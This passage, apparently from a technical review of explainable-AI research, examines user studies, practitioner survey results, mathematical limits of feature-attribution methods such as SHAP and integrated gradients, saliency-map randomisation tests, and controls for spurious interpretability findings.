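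Freiesleben and König argue that not every paper needs a human study, because the question of what counts as an explanation comes before the question of which explanations work well for a given person. Researchers could in principle skip the first question, but the number of candidate "explanations" is unlimited, so without a theory they have no sensible way to choose which ones to test.

Nauta and colleagues collect further objections to user studies from the literature. Small changes in a method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations, too many to show to people, and testing too early may lead researchers to abandon a good idea. The most serious objection is that participants favour simple explanations close to what they expect, which penalises methods that reflect the network's behaviour more accurately. This applies mainly to studies that ask people which explanations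 they like. Moshkovitz and colleagues instead recommend measuring whether explanations improve people's performance on a task, which removes much of the problem. They would also accept an automatic score in place of human participants if someone has shown that it predicts how well people do on that particular task.

The drug comparison works for a paper that claims to help doctors or loan applicants, but not for one that offers a faster way to compute SHAP scores, because that is a claim about computation and a human study would not test it. A human study also would not show that an explanation is faithful to the model, since people can be satisfied with, or even helped by, an explanation that misdescribes it. Suh and colleagues themselves exempt work that uses explanations for scientific discovery, where experts can check the discovery directly, though they believe such work is a small minority.

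The 89% of conference papers without a user study are therefore not all at fault. A more useful figure would be the share of papers that claim a benefit to people and never test it, but none of these surveys provides it. The closest is the 46% of the 237 Scopus papers that turned out to have no human study. Some of those had mentioned people because they trained a model on human data, and others because they compared its output with human labels.

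### What practitioners do

For the same ICML paper, Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed people who had used explanation methods in a recent project. *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (Srinivas, 2026) explains why. Srinivas and several co-authors had run a workshop on applications in 2023, received surprisingly few papers about them, and wondered whether the successful uses were hidden in industry or other academic fields. Forty-three people responded to the survey, and the main results cover the 34 who had used post-hoc methods. Respondents could choose several answers.

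| Question | Answers (out of 34) |
|---|---|
| Goal of the explanations | Understand patterns in data 20, enhance trust 20, debug or improve the model 18, comply with regulations 3 |
| Reason for choosing the method | Easy to implement or well documented 18, popular 16, backed by rigorous research 10 |
| How they checked correctness | Comparison with expert knowledge 15, sanity checks from the problem domain 13, quantitative metric 12, user study 4, no check 8 |
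| How much the method helped | Significantly 15, moderately 11, slightly 5, not at all 1, not applicable 2 |

These answers fit the critics' account quite well. The two most common goals are trust, which Freiesleben and König question as a purpose, and learning about the data, where it is easy to mistake an explanation of the prediction for an explanation of the real outcome. The most popular check compares the explanation with what experts already believe, so it measures plausibility. Of the eight people who made no check, five assumed the explanations were correct because they matched what they expected. Methods also varied, with the 24 people who used feature attribution naming 16 different techniques.

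Yet 26 of the 34 respondents (76.5%) said that the method had helped at least moderately. Their view deserves some weight because they knew their own projects. But 15 of the 34 also said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, so many may not have been able to judge this well. The respondents were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the 95% interval would run from about 60% to 88%. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who found explanations useful may have been more inclined to respond, and that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about tools they had misunderstood.

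The sample is also a poor guide to industry, because only 6 of the 34 respondents worked there and 24 were academics. It can't show whether companies have successful applications that they don't publish. Moshkovitz and colleagues also go beyond their data when they write that practitioners ignore existing metrics because nobody has shown that these matter to real work. A third of respondents did use a metric, and the questionnaire did not ask the others why they hadn't.

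### Whether foundations must come first

*Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about the framework of Guo and colleagues, complains that position papers on XAI are often too vague for authors to know when they have fixed the problem. Moshkovitz and colleagues at least offer a checklist that an author or reviewer could apply:

1. **Definition.** The paper states a precise goal, tied to a use and to the people it is for. Extracting "human-understandable concepts" without saying what a concept is would fail.
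2. **Falsifiable claims.** Some experiment could show the main claim to be false.
3. **Faithfulness.** The paper tests agreement with the model in a way that suits its goal. A convincing picture is not a test.
4. **Application.** There is a concrete real-world use, and "helps trust" is too vague to be one.
5. **Evaluation in context.** Intended users try the method in its intended setting or, where this is impossible, the authors use a substitute validated for the task.

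They give published examples for each item but acknowledge that perhaps no single paper satisfies all five. Srinivas says a paper isn't bad for missing some of them, and that his own papers don't necessarily meet all five. He makes one exception, for the second item, and says authors should consider removing claims that can't easily be refuted.

Their example of a good definition, the counterfactual explanation, shows a limit of the first item. In the case of the refused loan applicant, the formula is precise but doesn't specify whether the applicant's age may change. The checklist addresses this only if reviewers also require a statement of the intended use.

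One might object to the whole programme because methods usually come before foundations. Researchers discovered deep learning's architectures and algorithms well before anyone had a theory of why they worked, and that theory is still incomplete. New explanation methods can also give developers useful insights now, while foundational work may take years. If many current methods are broken, it may be better to discard them and try others than to build a theory around them.

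Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that they are not calling for a pause. They use "foundations" to mean clear goals and evaluations, not theorems about existing methods. They reject the comparison with deep learning because everyone could measure that field's progress as predictions became more accurate. They see no such measure in XAI, so they expect new ad-hoc methods to add to the confusion.

This is a good reply, but it supports a narrower conclusion than their paper's title. Deep learning progressed with an agreed measure but no agreed theory, so the comparison shows that explainable AI needs measures of success more than a definition of explanation. A team could learn which of two methods is better for debugging by counting how many planted faults developers find in an hour with each, even if no one has agreed on what an explanation is.

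## Mathematical results: what importance scores can show

Many practitioners use explanations to look for patterns in their data. Attribution methods have exact formulas, so researchers can determine mathematically whether a high score provides any information about the data or about how the model would respond to a change in its input.

### Noise with a high score

Age in the earlier loan example, which the model needed only to clean up another input, was a suppressor variable. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, study the same situation with a label $y$ that is 1 or −1 with equal probability and random noise $d$ that is independent of it. The model receives

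$$x_1 = y + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

As in the loan example, the perfect model is $f = x_1 - x_2 = y$, although $x_2$ alone predicts $y$ no better than chance.

For example, suppose $d$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. If $y = 1$ and $d = -3$, the inputs are −2 and −3, and the model correctly outputs 1.

| Method | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ (noise) |
|---|---|---|
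| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | −2 | 3 |
| SHAP, missing inputs filled in from random cases | −2 | 3 |
| SHAP, missing inputs filled in from cases that match the known inputs | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Permutation importance (whole dataset) | 20 | 18 |
| Covariance with the output (whole dataset) | 1 | 0 |

In the second and third rows, the noise looks like the reason for the prediction, and the only informative input seems to count against it. Permutation importance shuffles one input across the dataset and measures how much the model's squared error rises. It also gives the noise nearly as high a score as the signal.

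Wilming and colleagues derive scores for a more general version, in which the noise in the two inputs is only partly correlated. Gradients, LIME, SHAP, counterfactual explanations and permutation importance all assign the noise a nonzero score. The formula they print for integrated gradients is wrong for a linear model, but the correct one leads to the same conclusion unless the baseline contains the same amount of noise as the case. Keeping only the highest-scoring inputs doesn't help, because the weight on the noise can be more than twice the weight on the informative input. The methods that give the noise a score of exactly zero, such as the covariance in the last row, use the statistics of the data as well as the model. Using a readable model, as Rudin recommends, wouldn't help either, because the model here is already a single subtraction.

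Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, turn the example into a requirement, the statistical association property. A method has the property if any feature to which it gives a non-zero score $e_j$ is statistically associated with the label:

$$e_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y$$

They argue that most popular uses of attribution depend on this property. Without it, a scientist looking for genes linked to a disease may study one with no link to it. A developer looking for shortcuts can't tell whether a highlighted watermark predicts the label or whether the model is subtracting the watermark's effect from something else. A radiologist who sees that the model relies on tissue unrelated to cancer may reject a good model. A hospital that wants to know what to treat may pick a variable that changes the prediction but does nothing for the patient.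 Attribution can still answer the narrower question of which inputs the model's formula uses, which is all a developer needs to know to remove the unused ones.

Even "draws on" is ambiguous. Haufe and colleagues doubt that a model "uses" a feature when its output is statistically independent of that feature, as it is here. In the loan example, the applicant's score changes if a clerk mistypes her age, but it would have stayed the same if she had really been older, because her financial record would have shifted too. The first fact matters to an auditor enforcing a ban on age as an input, and the second to an auditor checking whether older applicants get lower scores.

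However, the property is too strict as a general definition of importance. Suppose the label is 1 exactly when two coins land on different sides. Neither coin alone is associated with the label, but together they determine it, and a method with the property would have to give both a score of zero. Haufe and colleagues list discovering interactions between genes among the uses people want from XAI, and such a method would miss interactions of this kind. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only a linear case and that models with interactions need a clearer definition of importance.

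It is also unclear how often suppressors matter in practice. Haufe and colleagues write that suppressors occur widely and give plausible examples, such as age in a model that has to correct blood pressure for it, or the lighting in a photograph. But they don't measure how often suppressors occur, and *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an earlier paper from the same group, acknowledges that the practical effect is hard to estimate. The derivations show that a high score is not sufficient evidence of an association. In a table with a few dozen columns, the analyst can easily check for an association by comparing the highlighted column directly with the label, but this comparison is much less informative for single pixels.

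### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients can't guarantee an answer even to questions that are only about the model, not the data. For instance, a loan applicant can't rely on them to learn whether a slightly higher income would raise her score.

Their theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. They define completeness for the scores $\phi_j$ as before, but with a baseline distribution $\mu$ in place of a single baseline:

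$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f(X)$$

Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. The user is asking about a neighbourhood of the feature's current value, from $x_j - \delta$ to $x_j + \delta$, and the theorem also needs two assumptions about this setting. First, the baseline must include some values outside the neighbourhood, as a black image or a training set nearly always does. Second, the class of possible models must contain functions that behave in the given way inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

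A model with a single feature is enough to show why the scores fail. Let $x$ be income in tens of thousands of euros, with a baseline of 0, and consider an applicant with $x = 4$. Model A's output rises steadily with income, from 0 at $x = 0$ to 0.5 at $x = 4$ and beyond. Model B's output rises faster, from 0 at $x = 0$ to 0.7 at $x = 3.5$, and then falls, passing through 0.5 at $x = 4$. Completeness requires the score for income to equal $f(4) - f(0)$, which is 0.5 for both models. A raise would help the applicant under model A and hurt her under model B, even though the score is the same. In general, one can choose any behaviour near $x$ and adjust the model elsewhere to produce any score. A positive score therefore doesn't imply that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the output is insensitive to the feature.

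To state this formally, let $\mathcal{F}_0$ be the models that behave one way near $x$ (rising, say) and $\mathcal{F}_1$ those that behave another way (falling). The user sees only the scores $\phi(f)$ and applies some rule $h$, which returns the probability of answering "falling". Under the assumptions above, every such rule satisfies

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0} \big[1 - h(\phi(f))\big] + \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\phi(f)) \;\le\; 1$$

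The first term is the chance of a correct answer for the least favourable rising model, and the second is the chance for the least favourable falling model. Someone who ignores the scores and answers "falling" with probability $\tau$ gets a total of $(1 - \tau) + \tau = 1$, and the scores can't improve on this "random guessing".

The comparison is a worst case over all models in the class, so it doesn't mean that the scores are wrong half the time on the networks people train in practice. Sarpong and Commey misread the result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions at once. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions, and the theorem limits what anyone can infer from their scores.

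Training might still favour networks for which the scores happen to be informative. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They varied one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and tested whether the scores showed which direction to change it in, and whether the output was sensitive to it at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did on the images. The image tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, so they provide little evidence about whether a whole patch of a heat map is informative.

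Many cases fall outside the theorem. If the model is linear, most attribution methods recover its behaviour. The gradient, which isn't complete, correctly answers questions about sufficiently small changes. Most importantly, the theorem doesn't limit what someone can learn by running the model again. For a model whose output can't change too abruptly, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether ten watermark pixels affect the output, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, but the applicant is asking about only one, so she can resubmit her application with a higher income.

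One of their examples fits the theorem less well than they suggest. A study of cancer trials had concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the survival measure. The theorem requires a feature with more than a few possible values, but an eligibility criterion has only two, because a trial either applies it or drops it. The study's inference is still unsafe, because a criterion can help in some combinations and harm in others, and these effects can average out to zero.

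*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and argues that failure is more surprising there than in a rich class of models. It proposes scoring groups of features together, which would at least suit images, where a single pixel seldom means anything.

### Questions the model never had to answer

The permutation scores in the table also rely on rows that could never occur in the data. In the noise example, the two inputs always differ by exactly 1, but shuffling might pair $x_1 = 4$ with $x_2 = -3$. The model then outputs 7, although the only labels are 1 and −1. Rows like this give the noise its score of 18.

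Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that if a model's inputs include sex and pregnancy status, shuffling either one will make the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. They simulated an outcome as a weighted sum of ten features, two of which were strongly correlated (0.9). With random forests and neural networks, permutation importance ranked these two above three others with the same weight, and often above a feature with a larger weight. The ranking was right when the features were independent. For a linear model it was right in both cases, because a straight line fitted in one region continues correctly into the next. A random forest fills regions without data with averages of cases that may lie far away. The ranking errors therefore arise when a flexible model is used with correlated features, which is very common.

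Permutation importance is the plainest example of extrapolation, but other methods also rely on it. LIME samples inputs around the one it explains, integrated gradients uses a series of darkened versions of a photograph, and activation maximisation constructs artificial images. Freiesleben and König list the belief that such extrapolation is harmless as their eighth misconception. They note that models with the same training data and similar accuracy make different predictions in regions without data, so an explanation that depends on those regions may describe a chance result of training.

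Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, extend this criticism to every non-trivial importance measure based on permutation, which they count SHAP among. One of their remedies is to shuffle only the part of a feature that the other features fail to predict. They prove that the shuffled rows follow the same distribution as the real ones if the dependence between the features has a particular mathematical form (a Gaussian copula). However, the score then reflects only what a feature adds to the others, so two near-duplicates may both appear unimportant. The remedy also would not fix the noise example, because a realistic shuffle of $x_2$ would still damage the predictions, since $x_2$ reveals the label once $x_1$ is known.

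### True to the model or true to the data

The two SHAP rows in the table differ in how they handle missing inputs, and researchers have argued for years over which is correct. Write $S$ for the features that have already joined the game and $\bar S$ for the rest. The candidates for the model's output at that stage are

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{obs}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

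The interventional version, on the left, fills in the missing values from random people. It never credits a feature that the model ignores, but it creates impossible inputs, such as pregnant men. The observational version fills them in from people who share the known values, which avoids impossible inputs but can credit features that the model never receives. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from four inputs, and observational SHAP gave some of the credit to body mass index, which was not one of the inputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) objects that the observational version requires a second model to describe how the features depend on one another. The two versions give the same scores when the features are independent.

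Chen and colleagues answer that the choice depends on the application. A refused borrower wants to know about the bank's model, so her explanation should be "true to the model". A biologist wants an explanation "true to the data", because the particular model she fitted doesn't interest her. To test the borrower's case, they used a large set of loans and reset each applicant's features to the average, one at a time, in the order of their SHAP scores. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they ordered the features by interventional scores than by observational ones. For the biologist's case, they took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational scores recovered more of the 40.

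The loan result is nearly true by definition. In a linear model with weights $\beta_i$ and feature averages $\mu_i$, the interventional score is $\beta_i (x_i - \mu_i)$, which is exactly the amount that resetting feature $i$ to its average would subtract from the output. The gene result is more informative, but it depends on the model as well as the scoring. Chen and colleagues first used a type of regression that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. When they switched to one that spreads weight across the group, the interventional scores improved too.

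The phrase "true to the data" also overstates what the observational version shows. In the noise example, this version gives 0.61 of the credit to an input that is independent of the label, more than it gives to the informative input. A biologist would be mistaken to read that score as a sign of association.

Freiesleben and König accept that probing a model outside its data can help with debugging and robustness checks. For most other purposes, they think people want to know how the model behaves where it is supposed to be competent. They suspect that many disputes about sampling are actually about what is to be explained, and the example of the clerk's typing error supports this. Someone who asks how the score responds to a wrong entry is asking about an unrealistic input, and should include such inputs in the sample. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026)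 still describes the choice of how to sample as controversial, which is odd if the answer depends only on what one wants to explain.

### Can a method be wrong?

Researchers have shown that many explanation methods can be manipulated into giving misleading results, and some critics conclude that the methods are wrong. Freiesleben and König list this conclusion as their seventh misconception. They argue that a method describes the aspect of the model that its formula specifies and leaves out the others because an explanation has to be simple. In their view, the manipulations show how hard explanations are to interpret.

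In the noise example, integrated gradients gives −2 and 3, and both numbers are correct because they are the terms in the model's sum. Freiesleben and König are right that the mistake is to read the 3 as "this input tells us about the label". But Haufe and colleagues point out that this defence defines the problem as whatever the algorithm solves. They note that the paper introducing LIME never specifies which features would have been the correct ones to highlight. Without a stated purpose, nobody can judge whether a method is right or wrong.

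Once a method has a stated purpose, it can be wrong. If a paper offers integrated gradients as a way to list the terms in a linear model, the 3 in the example is right. If it offers the same method for finding variables associated with a disease, the example proves that the method fails. Freiesleben and König similarly say that authors should explain how to interpret high, negative and near-zero values. For SHAP and integrated gradients on a neural network, the explanation would have to include a warning that a zero is compatible with any behaviour near the input. A program can also be wrong because it approximates its own formula badly, and nothing in their argument justifies that.

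They also argue, less convincingly, that someone may fool SHAP or LIME but not all techniques all the time. Bilodeau and colleagues' proof constructs a single model that receives the same misleading score from every complete and linear method with a given baseline. SHAP and integrated gradients could therefore agree perfectly and both mislead, and a reader might take their agreement as confirmation. Combining methods helps only if they fail for different reasons. In the income example, the gradient at $x = 4$ is positive for model A and negative for model B, so it shows a difference that the other two scores miss.

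## Randomisation tests: heat maps from networks that have learned nothing

A heat map that explains what a network has learned should look different for a network that has learned nothing. Researchers can check this even for photographs, where nobody knows the correct map. Before 2018 they mostly judged heat maps by eye, and Chaszczewicz notes that the papers on the popular gradient-based methods contained no quantitative evaluation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two repeatable tests, and researchers have argued about the results since.

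### The two tests

The first test replaces a network's trained weights with random ones. Adebayo and colleagues started at the top layer, nearest the output, and worked down towards the image, computing a new heat map at each stage. They randomised in 17 steps their main network, Inception v3, which sorts photographs into the categories of the ImageNet dataset. They also tested small networks trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and pictures of clothes.

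For the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it got more than 95% of them right. Because the shuffled labels were unrelated to the images, the network could only memorise them, and it did no better than chance on new images. They then compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same heat maps as one trained on the true diagnoses, those maps could not have explained anything about how scans relate to diagnoses.

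Adebayo and colleagues compared maps by eye and with four measures. Two measured how well the maps agreed in ranking pixels by score, one keeping the signs of the scores and the other ignoring them. The third, SSIM, compares patterns of brightness and contrast in small windows, and the fourth compares the directions of edges. As a check, they also compared heat maps with random noise and got values close to zero on all four measures.

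| Method | How it makes the map | Result of randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Rate of change of the class score for each pixel | Map changes a lot (pass) |
| Grad-CAM | Weighted sum of the grids in the last convolutional layer | Map changes (pass) |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Map barely changes (fail) |
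| Guided Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation map multiplied by Grad-CAM map | Map barely changes (fail) |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Gradients multiplied by the input | Outline stays, signs change (mixed) |

Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the table suggests. Its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals after randomisation, as measured by SSIM, as those of guided backpropagation.

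The label test gave similar results. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as positive evidence when the network had only memorised random labels. In another example, the guided backpropagation map for a network that had learned to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a network with completely random weights.

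Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector on three photographs. An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness and uses neither a model nor training data. Its output closely resembled some of the heat maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. Edges often lie on the object that the label names, so a viewer who expects the network to rely on that object will take such a picture as confirmation.

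### Why the outline stays

Their main example was a photograph of a junco. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the bird was still visible after they had randomised many layers. The rank correlation stayed high when they ignored signs, but when they counted signs it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

Both results follow from multiplying by the input. Here are four pixels with invented numbers, scored by gradient times input:

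| Brightness | Gradient, trained | Score, trained | Gradient, random | Score, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | −1 | −0.1 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The two sets of gradients have little in common, but in both networks dark pixels get small scores and bright ones get large scores. The rank correlation between the two maps is 0.8 if signs are ignored and −0.4 if they are included. Over many pixels with random signs, the signed correlation would average zero. Heat maps often show only the size of a score, so viewers see the part that comes from the photograph.

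Sundararajan and Taly (2018), the inventors of integrated gradients, had raised this point before the full paper appeared. They were responding to an earlier workshop paper by the same team, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), which reported that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. In their reply, *A Note about*, they blamed two choices in the analysis, dropping the signs and counting black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives these pixels a score of zero for every network, so they tie in both rankings and push the correlation towards 1. When Sundararajan and Taly left them out, the correlation fell to about 0.4. They got about the same correlation, 0.42, by multiplying the images by two unrelated sets of random numbers, so a correlation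 of about 0.4 is expected from maps that share only the image.

They did not claim to have shown that integrated gradients is trustworthy, and they agreed that visualisation needs more work. The scores do depend on the network. But most people look at the picture rather than the scores, and Adebayo and colleagues are right that an analyst could mistake the picture from a network trained on random labels for a real explanation.

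Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, measured how much of the similarity between maps before and after randomisation comes from multiplying by the input. When they removed this step from integrated gradients, the structural similarity score (SSIM) fell to almost half. For a language model that classified film reviews, the maps changed completely with or without the multiplication. A word's score is a sum over hundreds of numbers that represent the word, and the positive and negative terms largely cancel, so there is no outline to preserve.

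However, without the multiplication, the scores no longer add up to the change in the output. They also measure something different, as in the example of the applicant with four missed payments.

Outlines can also appear without any multiplication by the input. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single convolutional layer, which slides a 3-by-3 grid of weights $w$ over the image, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

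$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the response is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform patch of sky, $a$ is the same at all nine positions, so every pixel in the patch gets the same gradient. At the edge of a wing, some positions switch on or off and the gradient changes. The edge therefore shows up in the map, whether $w$ is trained or random. This gradient is an exact description of how the random network responds to small changes, so an outline on a map doesn't prove that the method is faulty.

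### Does the result depend on the task?

A random network may respond most strongly to the same parts of an image that a trained network needs. For example, an MNIST image contains a digit on an empty background. If a random network reacts to the digit at all, good explanations of both the random and the trained network will highlight it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this is confounding, because the task determines both what the network learns and which images the experimenter uses to compare the maps.

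They designed tasks for which the correct map should differ from that of a random network. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete. In another, they added a rectangle or an empty circle to digits and trained one network to name the digit and a second to name the added shape. In the third, they placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label.

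Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed all three redesigned tests. For the paired pictures, the two methods highlighted the espresso when the network had learned the task and both pictures when it had not. The evidence is mostly example images, and the network for the paired pictures was only about 77% accurate. Still, a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. They don't make its maps more useful on ordinary photographs with one object in the middle, where maps from trained and randomised networks can look the same.

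Test results also depend on the network's architecture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied four heat-map methods to three networks that locate objects in photographs. Using 15 images, they scored by eye how much the maps changed after randomisation. On one detector, all four methods got the same high score, including guided backpropagation. This detector has none of the units at which guided backpropagation removes negative values, so the method reduces to the plain gradient. On another detector, guided backpropagation scored much worse than integrated gradients. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the first detector is more interpretable. That goes too far, because a map that turns into noise after randomisation could also have been wrong beforehand.

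### Flaws in the procedure

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. Several of them had invented layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), one of the methods that rank badly. For two patches $A$ and $B$ at the same place in two maps, SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

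where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is small. A program that ignored the network and drew new random dots each time would therefore get an almost perfect result. Gradients of deep networks are themselves very noisy, which could explain part of their success.

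Binder and colleagues also show that randomising from the top leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above can't either, whether their weights are trained or random, so a faithful map must leave the grass blank in both cases. In some networks, skip connections carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the layer's output. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for ImageNet's 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores, so the explanation should not have changed much either.

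Guided backpropagation and LRP did much better than the gradient in a different kind of test, which blurs the highest-scoring regions and measures how far the prediction falls. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of test also has problems. They accept that changing the weights should change the explanation, but recommend using randomisation tests only to detect whether the explanation changes at all.

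Their argument about intact lower layers explains the results for partly randomised networks but doesn't directly explain the X-ray example, in which every layer was random and the guided backpropagation map still looked the same.

If the heat maps for trained and random networks look alike on a given task, a viewer can't use them to find what the network learned in training, such as a shortcut. Chaszczewicz points out that this failure does not prove the method ignores the weights in general. Before relying on a heat map, a developer should therefore repeat the test with her own network and data, which takes little more work than producing a few extra maps.

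Passing the randomisation test proves even less than failing it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy. Maps of random dots pass it. Reversing every score in a passing method's maps would also produce a pass, because the correlation between the trained and randomised networks' maps stays the same when both are reversed. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient times input and LRP to use the gradients for all labels, not only the chosen one, and both methods then pass. The modification may also improve the maps, but passing the test isn't enough to show that.

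### Dead salmon

Testing a method where there is nothing to find is useful for more than heat maps. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis, which did not correct for the number of tests, found places in the brain that appeared to respond. A scan contains many small volumes, and testing 1,000 of them at the 5% level would produce about 50 false alarms on average, even in a brain with no activity.

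*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, describes similar results for neural networks. One example uses BERT, a language model, with all its weights set at random. The experimenters fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged its activations over each sentence, and tested whether the main patterns of variation in each layer correlated with the reviewer's opinion. Without a correction, some of the correlations were nominally significant. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations, also had some success at predicting the opinion. The paper cites similar findings for other methods, including sparse autoencoders, which extract features from language models.

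A correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations, but a probe can also succeed because the sentence itself contains the information. Even a random network gives the word "awful" its own set of numbers, so a probe can learn that sentences containing it are negative, although the network has learned nothing.

The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on the trained network and on many untrained ones:

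1. Choose a score $T$ for how well an explanation fits, such as the accuracy of a probe.
2. Compute it for the trained network ($T_{\text{obs}}$) and for $B$ networks of the same design with random weights ($T_1, \dots, T_B$).
3. Calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 controls, the trained network has to beat all of them to reach $p = 1/21$, or about 0.048. The paper claims that no dead-salmon results can pass this test when the controls are fully random. That is slightly too strong, because up to 5% of them can still pass a test at the 5% level.

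Three experiments with 100 controls each show how much the choice of comparison matters. Probes on every layer of trained BERT predicted the opinion in film reviews far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers beat the controls. The third experiment tested whether a probe on a small language model, Pythia-160m, could predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The controls kept the trained numbers for each word and randomised only the layers above. Those numbers alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and about 38% after passing through the random layers. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the last few layers. Someone who compared the model only with guessing would have credited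 the trained layers with all of the probe's success.

On 1,000 sentences, this probe can't separate what BERT has learned from what any network of its design passes along, so these results don't show that trained BERT lacks information about opinions.

The test is also less suitable for judging heat maps than for judging claims about learning. For attribution methods, the paper suggests measuring how well the scores match the effects of changing the inputs. For a linear model explained by gradient times input, with zero standing for an absent feature, the match is perfect whether the weights are trained or random, so $p = 1$ and a completely faithful explanation fails the test. A random network differs from a dead fish because it does compute something, and a good method should describe that computation correctly.

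*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can go wrong:

- **Estimation error.** The result depends on the sample or the random seed, or comes from running many tests without a correction.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the chosen type fits badly, as when a straight line has to stand for a sharp curve.
- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well.
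- **Mismatch between measurement and claim.** A probe shows that one can read a property from the activations, and the researcher reports that the network computes or uses it.

The random BERT example involves both estimation error and mismatch. The paper presents non-identifiability as the deeper problem and illustrates it with a network small enough to check by hand. The input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal units, $A$ and $B$, each copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. A researcher who switches off $B$ finds that the network still works and concludes that $A$ produces the output. Another researcher switches off $A$ and concludes that $B$ produces it. Both explanations reproduce every output. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple.

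A different experiment, setting $X$ to 0 and forcing $A$ to 1, rules out the explanation that mentions only $B$, because that explanation predicts 0 and the network outputs 1. Forcing $B$ to 1 rules out the explanation that mentions only $A$, which leaves the one that includes both units. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which experiments would separate the explanations. Comparison with random networks can't replace these experiments, since it would only show that training produced something for both explanations to fit. Until someone finds the right experiment, the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit.

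## Benchmarks: scoring heat maps with and without a known answer

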